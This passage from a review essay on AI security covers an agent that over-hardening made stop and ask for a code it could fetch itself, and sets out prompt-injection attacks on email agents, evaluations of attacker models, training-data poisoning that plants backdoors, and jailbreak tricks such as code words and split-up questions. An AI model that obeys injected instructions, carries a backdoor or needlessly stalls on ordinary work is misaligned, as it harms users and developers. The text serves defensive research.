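*S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. *E* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the techniques on the list explain the new attack. A successful rewording of an old trick has an *E* near 1 and earns almost no bonus.

He and colleagues also used this measure to estimate how well each collection covered a set of attacks from other sources. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. A language model assigns these scores, and the team has not checked them against human judgment. But OpenAI independently ran into a similar problem. When it trained an early attacker against a single defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of tricks, and OpenAI had to add many different defenders to get more variety.

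### What hardening costs the user

Some of the best security figures in the table came with a large drop in the agent's ability to do ordinary tasks, which also leaves an attacker less to exploit. Llama-8B finished 40.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before any training, but 15.5% after it learned by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) identify one way this happens. They asked a hardened model to change a password from start to finish. The task required a verification code, which the model could retrieve with its own tools. The original model fetched the code and completed the change, but the hardened model stopped and asked the user for the code. Agents often need to follow instructions they find while working, but training had punished the hardened model for following directions in tool results and had given it few examples in which following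 them was right.

Researchers have made progress on this problem. *RAISED* trains a model on many tasks that it can finish only by acting on a tool's legitimate guidance, and teaches it to behave the same whether or not an injection is present. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and reduced ordinary usefulness by one percentage point. An earlier method was about as secure but reduced usefulness by seven points. However, these tests used only static attacks.

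He and colleagues took a different approach. Their full system also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. With this training, Llama-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before any training. Adaptive attackers with about 250 attempts per task succeeded on zero to four of the 40 hard tasks, depending on the model. For the most vulnerable model, GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate of the stronger of two attacks fell from 92.5% to 10%. But a language model with only 4 billion parameters wrote those attacks, and later evidence suggests that this matters a great deal.

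### One email task under CaMeL

Hardening relies on the model to decide whether to follow injected instructions, whereas system-level defences leave that decision to ordinary software. The system-level design that has attracted the most attention is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on an idea from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), in which one language model plans and has access to tools while a second, without tools, reads the untrusted text.

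Willison illustrates CaMeL with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind Bob of tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address from it, send a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and marks it as untrusted.
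3. The second model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only something in the form of an email address, so the second model cannot pass back a new instruction.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before anything goes out, the interpreter checks a rule: the assistant may write without asking only to recipients whom the user trusts. If the address is unknown, the user has to approve the message.

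If the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox, they have no effect on the plan, because the planning model never reads them and the program contains no such step. A cleverer injection might cause the second model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. In Willison's original design, if the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a document, the attacker would then have received it. CaMeL's rule about recipients catches the substitution.

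The program fixes the structure of the task before any untrusted text arrives, as a prepared statement does for a database query. But the address can still cause harm without changing that structure, so CaMeL also has to track where each value came from.

The protection has moderate drawbacks in task completion and token use. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kinds it covers succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. When He and colleagues ran CaMeL on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, an average of 1.7% of attacks succeeded. Under attack, the agent finished 37% of its users' tasks, compared with 44% without a defence.

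CaMeL's inventors do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write the security rules and keep them up to date, and users may tire of approval requests. The design also does not stop an email from making the assistant write a misleading summary, because this involves no forbidden action. Information can also leak through side channels, which are aspects of a program's behaviour that its designers did not intend as output. In one of the inventors' demonstrations, an attacker learned something from whether the program stopped with an error.

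Among other designs, FIDES labels data and tracks the labels as the agent works, while FORGE checks each action against a set of formal rules. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) reviews a catalogue of more restrictive patterns, designed to prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Progent and the problem of changing permissions

CaMeL makes its plan from the user's request alone. This is awkward when the user says "do what Alice asks in her email," because the assistant cannot know which tools it needs until it has read the message. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for such cases.

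Progent checks every tool call against a list of permitted calls. In one example, the list at first allows an assistant only to search for Alice's email. That email asks the assistant to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes adding permissions to read mail and post to Slack. When the assistant finds out which Slack account belongs to the user, the model proposes limiting posts to that account. One of the recent emails then turns out to contain an injection that tells the assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger.

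This may mislead the model that writes the permissions into proposing to let the assistant send mail. Progent therefore checks each proposal with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. The new list takes effect at once if it allows nothing that the old one forbade; otherwise, someone has to approve it. Even an injection that misleads the models can't expand the assistant's permissions without that approval.

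On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate to 3.9%, down from 70.3%. Only 6% of the proposed changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a user would not face constant approval requests. Progent also helped models that already resisted attacks well. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

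For these results, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having the system automatically approve every request for wider permissions. In that setting the solver blocks nothing, and security depends on whether the model that writes the permissions recognizes the injection. The headline figures therefore do not measure Progent's main guarantee. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the permissions, but that result depends on a careful reviewer.

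Narisetty and colleagues, who build security tools for agents, repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in both roles. Progent reduced the average success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, which presented the malicious action as a step the user had already authorised, succeeded 2.6% of the time. Its milder wording probably made the agent less likely to obey, so the weakness of the attack may explain the low figure as much as Progent does. One of the three task groups was also uninformative, because no injection in it succeeded even without Progent.

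The drawbacks in this test were much larger than CaMeL's. The agent completed 27.1% of user tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model. A stronger model might write better permissions that block fewer legitimate actions, but a company using a cheap model in its email assistant would have to expect drawbacks of this kind.

### A stronger attacker

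In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the leading models' low scores on arena attacks meant that prompt injection was nearly solved. They built 100 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an unrelated tool call that the attacker wants the agent to make. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a set of health readings. Sixteen attacking agents worked in teams and shared notes, with a combined 320 attempts at each scenario. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted.

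The target actions were deliberately harmless, so that they tested only whether the model keeps to its user's instructions. A model that would otherwise follow injected instructions may still refuse to steal a password because theft is harmful. Harmless actions can also matter for security, since an attacker could combine several of them, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, into a ransomware attack.

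The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each target resisted every attack. The last column covers all 320 attempts, and the others cover only the first 150. The last three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking | Argon, all attempts |
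|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Argon appeared secure against the other attackers, but when Argon was also the attacker, its attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 by the end. The three Flash models were similarly effective as attackers, but Argon was far more effective than they were against Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

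Experience also helped the attackers. In most runs, they worked from a fixed list of techniques. When Argon instead started with an empty list and added to it after each success, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon's attacks in only 5% of scenarios, down from 34%.

Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models with more general hacking skill are better at prompt injection, since Argon also scored far above the other attackers on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from Argon. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on that test and Kimi K3 32%, yet Argon resisted both about 97% of the time.

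The figures in the table are not the rates at which real agents would fail, because the team switched off the safety classifiers and other protections that normally surround Gemini models, and because a harmless request gives a model less reason for suspicion than a harmful one. In a separate test, the team used AgentDojo's malicious goals to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash as customers get it, with its outer defences on. GLM-5.3 as the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%), compared with about 89% against the same model in the main study. Attackers had only 25 attempts instead of 150, so the outer defences do not explain the whole difference, but the results show that test conditions can greatly change the success rate.

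### Whether the defences kept pace

The study allows a rough measurement of pace because each Gemini model served as both attacker and defender. Against an attacker of its own generation, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted attack in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Argon in 87%. After one large improvement, Google's defences roughly kept up with the attackers that its new models made possible. The last comparison is less exact because Argon is a more capable kind of model than the Flash series.

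Models already in use did not keep up with better attackers. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell from 82% to 31% when Argon replaced 3.7 Flash as the attacker, although the target model had not changed. A company that built its email assistant on 3.7 Flash and tested it carefully at the time would now be relying on an outdated result. Developers probably have to renew resistance that comes from training whenever a much better attacker becomes available.

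How soon that happens in practice depends on who can use the better attacking model. Google's researchers ran Argon without its safety classifiers, which an outsider would first have to get around. Criminals can run open-weight models freely, but the three in this study succeeded against Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts. That low success rate will last only until open models attack as well as Argon does now.

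Models evidently do not become resistant to injections just by becoming more capable. GLM-5.3 did more than twice as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash on the hacking test, but as a target it resisted Argon in 1% of scenarios, compared with 34% for 3.8 Flash. Together with OpenAI's experiment on self-play, this suggests that deliberate work on defence, rather than general gains in ability, produced much of the improvement since 2024.

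That work has made older attacks nearly useless against the best models, but a capable and patient attacker can still fool even those. Other models lack good resistance, as the results for the three open-weight models show.

System-level designs could reduce what an attacker gains by being more persuasive. CaMeL's rule about recipients holds however persuasive the attacker is, because persuasion can't turn an unknown address into a trusted one. A more capable attacker can still look for harm that the rules permit, for side channels, or for a way to talk the user into approving a message. Tests with the strongest attackers of 2026 provide little evidence of how hard that would be. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models, and the Google DeepMind team removed the outer protections from its main test, so neither study tested its attacker against a design like CaMeL or Progent.

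## Why research finds more attacks than defences

Researchers have broken many published defences against prompt injection, and some think the field is better at attacking AI systems than at protecting them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) measures the imbalance by counting the attack and defence papers cited in 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, which review and organise earlier work on a subject. The count excludes surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

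That gap is modest, and it depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The table shows how the total changes when either one is left out. The three rows marked "with duplicates" add up Zhang's figures for the separate reviews, so a paper counts once for every review that cites it.

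| Papers counted | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 reviews, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 reviews, with duplicates | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks, with duplicates | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified robustness, with duplicates | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Papers from security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| Papers from AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |

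The difference between venues is larger. All four leading security conferences publish more attack papers than defence papers, with attack-to-defence ratios from 1.95 to 3.5. Four big AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) publish slightly more defence papers, with ratios from 0.71 to 0.95. Computer vision conferences are an exception among AI venues, with ratios from 4.6 to 17, though the highest are probably based on very few defence papers.

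Zhang reports a mean ratio of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper for another group of surveys, based on 15 of the 16. That figure is too high for two reasons. It leaves out a survey that cites 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers, and including it lowers the mean to 2.03. Averaging ratios also exaggerates any imbalance, since one survey at 4 to 1 and another at 1 to 4 average more than 2 to 1. Together, the 16 surveys cite 641 attack papers and 442 defence papers, or 1.45 to 1.

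Counting citations in reviews has inherent limits. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how reviewers describe the field, not everything it produces, and that they under-represent recent work. Some labels are also debatable. For example, Zhang classes tools that defeat facial recognition as attacks, although the people who use them may be protecting their own privacy.

A paper count also doesn't measure whether the defences work. Many of the 518 may be no better than the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke. If so, attacks outnumber working defences by much more than 1.24 to 1. Attack papers can mislead too. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send in only their updates, and some attacks reconstruct private data from an update. Zhang notes that these attacks are often strongest when each update comes from a single training example, a condition very favourable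 to the attacker.

### Why attacks are easier to produce and publish

Research finds more attacks than defences partly because attacks are easier to prove. One successful example is enough to show that an attack works, and enough to refute the claim that a defence stops every attack within its threat model. Getting the email assistant to forward a single mailbox is therefore a publishable result. Someone who builds a detector for the messages that cause this has to show that it works with different models and against attackers who adapt to it, without blocking ordinary mail or slowing the assistant down.

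New products also give researchers a steady supply of new targets to attack. Applying a known technique to the latest model counts as a contribution if nobody has tried it yet. Zhang points to membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Papers on it surged after the GPT models appeared, and many of them relied on weak tests.

Reputation also favours research on attacks. Finding a weakness still looks insightful after the system's maker has fixed it, but a defence that someone later breaks looks like a mistake. Even a defence that works may interfere with another one. For example, making a model harder to fool may make it less private, so a careful author has more side effects to test for.

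Defences also tend to cost more to build. A laboratory with off-the-shelf equipment can copy a neural network by measuring physical signals from the chip that runs it. Preventing this may require new hardware, which a university can rarely design and put into production.

Finally, companies have good reason to protect their models but little reason to publish how they do it. One review of model theft reports being "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of threat. Such solutions may exist but be unpublished, so the shortage of defences could be smaller than it appears.

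Zhang infers these causes from the reviews and does not test them. There are no figures, for example, on how often conferences reject defence papers. The differences between venues show that the logical asymmetry cannot be the whole explanation, because it applies equally at NeurIPS and at a security conference. AI conferences may value defences more. They may also test them less severely, which would fit the record on adversarial examples, where seven of nine defences accepted by ICLR in one year soon failed. If so, a balanced ratio of attack to defence papers at an AI conference does not necessarily mean better protection.

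### Is the imbalance a problem?

One reply to Zhang is that researchers in a young field should map the threats before they build defences, because early defences will protect against the wrong threats. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people believed, as one review of attacks on federated learning did.

Zhang answers that researchers have studied adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction for years, so another attack in those areas adds little. Zhang also argues that the gap should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened from 2017 to 2022. This second argument is weak because the gap is measured as a difference in the number of papers, which increases when both kinds of research grow, even if their ratio stays the same. The apparent narrowing after 2022 is no more informative, because reviews take years to include recent papers.

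The first answer is better, but it applies only to subjects that researchers have already explored. AI agents are newer, so mapping is still worthwhile for them. Until October 2026, for example, nobody had shown that poisoned web text could still make an agent run an attacker's commands after a full course of clean training.

Another reply is that there are enough defence papers but too few defences in use. Many defences slow a system down, make its answers worse or require changes to hardware, and more papers will not solve these problems. Zhang accepts that this may be right in some areas, but argues that private engineering does not build up shared knowledge of what works.

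The evidence suggests that some security problems need wider adoption of existing defences, while others need more research. SQL injection persists decades after a fix was invented, and tighter permissions might have limited several of the losses of 2026. More papers would have done little in these cases. But wider adoption of the twelve broken defences would have given companies false confidence. Whether a problem needs research or adoption therefore depends on whether a defence that survives serious testing already exists. With data poisoning, for example, researchers worked out the attack well before anyone had a dependable defence. Counting papers cannot establish whether such a defence exists.

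### How many documents it takes to plant a backdoor

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. This made larger models seem safer, because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

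They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

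The backdoor was deliberately simple. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase. To test this, the team gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the text it wrote. A rise of more than 50 meant the writing had visibly degraded.

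The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

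Further experiments supported the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. In one, the team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whether those examples made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The pattern also held when the team poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, even with a hundred times more clean data.

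Making a model produce gibberish is much less serious than stealing someone's emails, however. The main experiment only used models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the team did not check whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The team also placed the documents in the training data themselves, which a real attacker cannot do.

### What later experiments changed

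Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it would be to get the documents in by posting comments on other people's websites. They did not post anything on live sites. Instead, they inserted text into stored copies of pages and ran it through the kind of software that developers use to prepare training data. The chance that an attempt succeeds is a product of three probabilities:

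0.034 (the page has comments) × 0.719 (the text extractor keeps the comment) × 0.055 (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. This would be a lot of work by hand, but Graf and colleagues consider it feasible with automated posting. They ruled out online adverts as a route because the software does not extract text from them.

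The evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is less reassuring. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned to plant a backdoor. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run commands chosen by the attacker. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

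In one version the trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the victim's machine, so the attacker would not have to plant it. The largest agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other content, the figure for the largest agent was 10.5%. Without a trigger the agents almost never misbehaved, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so a customer trying one out would not have noticed the poisoning.

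Harmful behaviour seems to require far more poisoned documents than gibberish does, so these results do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 500,000 documents into the training data through comments would take attempts on nearly 400 million pages, most of which have no comment section. An attacker with a better route would need fewer attempts.

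It is also unclear whether larger models are always more vulnerable. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor grew stronger as model size increased. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over another. After instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in their smallest model, but under 15% remained in one ten times larger. The two teams planted different behaviours in models of mostly different sizes, and all the models were small by 2026 standards.

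### Defences against poisoning in 2026

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning by when they act. Developers can remove suspicious data before training, limit its influence during training, or examine the finished model.

The obvious approach is to remove the poisoned data, and ordinary filters already discard most of it. But these filters are designed to catch low-quality pages, not attacks, and in the tests by Graf and colleagues they kept natural comments only slightly more often than malicious ones. Rewriting the data with a language model worked better against crude poison. It removed the signal from gibberish like that used by Souly and colleagues, but left about two thirds of planted false claims intact.

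Some poisoned training data may contain nothing that a filter can detect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model instructed to love the United Kingdom wrote short answers to general questions. The researchers deleted every answer that referred to the country or showed detectable warmth towards it, but other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the United Kingdom. None of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped this, even when the filtering model had been told exactly how the attack worked or when another model paraphrased every answer.

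The attacker in *Phantom Transfer* had a large advantage because all the training answers in the main experiments were poisoned. When the team mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. The rule that Souly and colleagues found therefore does not hold for every kind of poisoning, and a developer can get some protection against this kind by diluting any one source.

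Training on more clean data can also help. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, it slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it.

Most of the new work is on examining finished models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner built at Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it works in three steps:

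1. It prompts the suspect model in a way that makes it repeat text it has memorised. Backdoored models tend to leak the examples that poisoned them.
2. It looks for recurring fragments in that text, which might contain the trigger.
3. It tests each fragment for signs of a trigger. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

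*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still raise no false alarms on a sample of 13 about 5% of the time. The rate matters because backdoors are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner flagged 1% of clean models, it would raise about eleven false alarms for every backdoor it found.

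The scanner also needs the model's parameters, so customers cannot use it on a model they reach only through a company's service. It works less well when the backdoor produces varied output, such as insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise of the first step on a different backdoor, triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This suggests that triggers based on meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases, although the paper did not test the complete scanner.

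*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding backdoor triggers on about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The defender knew which bad behaviour to look for but not the trigger, and had no training data or clean model for comparison. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the trigger itself. A much simpler method, which tried about 24,000 single tokens and ranked them by how often each caused the behaviour, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

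The team made the simple method's task easier by putting the real trigger on the list. A defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary one at a time, but a list of 24,000 tokens can form about 14 trillion three-token sequences. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. But they noticed that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could alert a defender who never finds the trigger.

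Researchers also disagree over how much a defender must know. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing its purpose, because models contain countless harmless behaviours that work the same way. For example, a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has, in a sense, a trigger. Microsoft's scanner is a counterexample, but only for the backdoors it handles well. Benchmark results may also overstate how well such tools work. Yan, Mo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that detectors did much worse on backdoors planted with more or less intensive training than usual.

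A backdoor is easier to remove if the defender already knows its trigger, and *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender does. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then removes it, hoping that the unknown one relies on the same internal mechanisms and will disappear too.

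Hu and colleagues think the most practical protection is to check what the agent does. However well the poison is hidden, the agent must eventually issue a command, so the system-level defences used against prompt injection apply here too. They suit this backdoor, which always produces the same kind of command, but would not catch a coding agent that slipped a subtle flaw into a program it was asked to write.

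### Whether to publish attacks

Souly and colleagues published their findings but withheld their code and data. Anthropic argues that publication was right because poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. Defenders who believed that poisoning a large model took 155,000 documents might not have looked for 250. Anthropic thinks attackers learned less, because their main difficulty is getting any document into the training data.

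The argument about who moves last depends on the defender's ability to find the poison. *Phantom Transfer* and *ToxScreen* show that this ability is limited, and Graf and colleagues point out that a developer who finds a problem late may have to retrain the model from scratch. The argument about what attackers learned is stronger, because knowing the number 250 does not give them a tool, and the backdoor involved does little harm.

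A year later, by contrast, Hu and colleagues released the code for a more dangerous attack. Other researchers can use it to reproduce the backdoors and test defences on them, which is difficult without poisoned agents. The code also saves attackers some work, although they would still have to get the poison into somebody's training data. Neither team could measure how much its decision helped attackers and defenders.

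Kurakin and colleagues report that most teams developing adaptive prompt injection attacks now withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse, so other researchers can reproduce almost none of these attacks when a new leading model comes out. The only open tool Kurakin's group could use, Siren, rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models.

The fear is reasonable, since attackers could use a model trained to write injections as it is, unlike a finding about document counts. But withholding the model makes defences harder to test. The ranking of Anthropic's own models changed when Gray Swan built a stronger attacker, and outsiders with only weak tools cannot tell whether another company's claim of robustness would also change under a stronger attack. Researchers who build defences cannot try the best attacks on them either, so they publish weak tests, and someone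 with a better attack later breaks the defence. Secrecy about attacks may therefore contribute to the shortage of credible defences.

The argument for full disclosure is based on these drawbacks of withholding details, and on the chance to correct both exaggerated and underestimated threats. For instance, Souly and colleagues described their experiments in detail, which allowed Draganov and colleagues to show that the rule about absolute numbers has exceptions. The argument is least persuasive when a tool works immediately against products in use and no fix is available.

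Delaying publication is a sensible compromise if the maker of a product can use the time to repair it, as with the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome. Prompt injection as a whole has no complete fix, so the delay needs a different end point. Researchers could release an attack tool once the leading models resist it. Many attacks from the human competition of 2025 had stopped working on those models a year later, and publishing such attacks would make old results reproducible at little risk to the models' users. People who still rely on older models, or on open models with poor resistance, would face more risk.

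Restricted sharing means giving the tool only to testers its owner trusts. Gray Swan already does something similar when it runs the same attacks on models from several companies. An independent body could hold the strongest tools, run them on each new model and on proposed defences, and publish the success rates without the attacks. But outsiders would have to trust its results, and tool owners might exclude small university groups or rivals from access. Each additional holder also makes a leak more likely.

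These options can apply to different parts of the same research. For a trained attacker like GPT-Red, a team could publish the method and success rates immediately, let outside testers run the attacker under supervision, and keep its parameters private for as long as the attacker works on widely used products. Defence researchers could then learn whether a new design withstands a strong attack without receiving a tool that could be used against other systems.

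## How research results reach developers

A defence that survives the strongest available attack protects nobody until a developer builds it into a product. Transfer is the step from a published result to a changed product. The result can also be an attack, because a developer who learns of one may repair the weakness behind it. There are four main routes:

| Route | What the developer changes | Example for an email assistant |
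|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's parameters | The model learns to ignore injections that researchers have found |
| Adding a classifier | A second model that checks inputs or outputs | The classifier blocks messages that seem to contain hidden instructions |
| Restricting permissions | The ordinary software that allows or refuses actions | The assistant can write only to known addresses |
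| Patching a reported flaw | The component that let a particular attack through | The mail window stops loading images from unknown servers |

Google combines several defenses for the agent in its Chrome browser. It trained the Gemini model on known attacks and added a second model that checks the actions the agent proposes. According to Google Cloud, the design also limits the agent to websites relevant to its current task.

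Only someone who controls a model's parameters can retrain it. A small company whose email assistant runs on another firm's model has to wait for that firm to retrain it, but the company can add a classifier or restrict the assistant's permissions itself.

### A classifier from first paper to product

Anthropic has described in detail how one defence, Constitutional Classifiers, moved from research into a product. It is designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that each work on the great majority of harmful requests in some field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An untrained person would need correct answers to many questions in a row to build one. With a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, their chance of getting all ten would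 be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A defence that leaks some answers could therefore still prevent much of the harm, although an attacker who can retry failed steps would have a better chance.

The team makes most of the training data with language models:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and obtaining restricted chemicals is forbidden.
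2. A model that has had no training to refuse writes requests of every kind on the list, and answers to them.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones, including some that take several turns.
5. The researchers add harmless requests and answers from contractors, so that the classifiers learn to leave ordinary conversations alone.

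Two classifiers learn from this data. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. If a new danger appears, the researchers can change the constitution and generate new data.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none contained more than five answers with that model's full detail.

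Many of the best reports exploited the grading instead of the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, and others got very long answers that earned points through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on an ordinary software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype was impractical as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version to block help with chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more than the model would have without it, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. But the participants had attacked the prototype,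 so the best evidence of security did not come from the version that was practical to use.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, as The Decoder reported. The system withstood attacks for five days, but four of the 339 active participants eventually got past all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic considered a true universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 version

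*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the original design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble them, which got the question past the classifier that checked prompts. An attacker could also have the model use code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings". The classifier that checked answers did not have access to the prompt, so it could not identify what the words stood for. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

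The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the team looked for ways to reduce this. In the final design, a probe first checks every conversation. A probe is a weighted sum of numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

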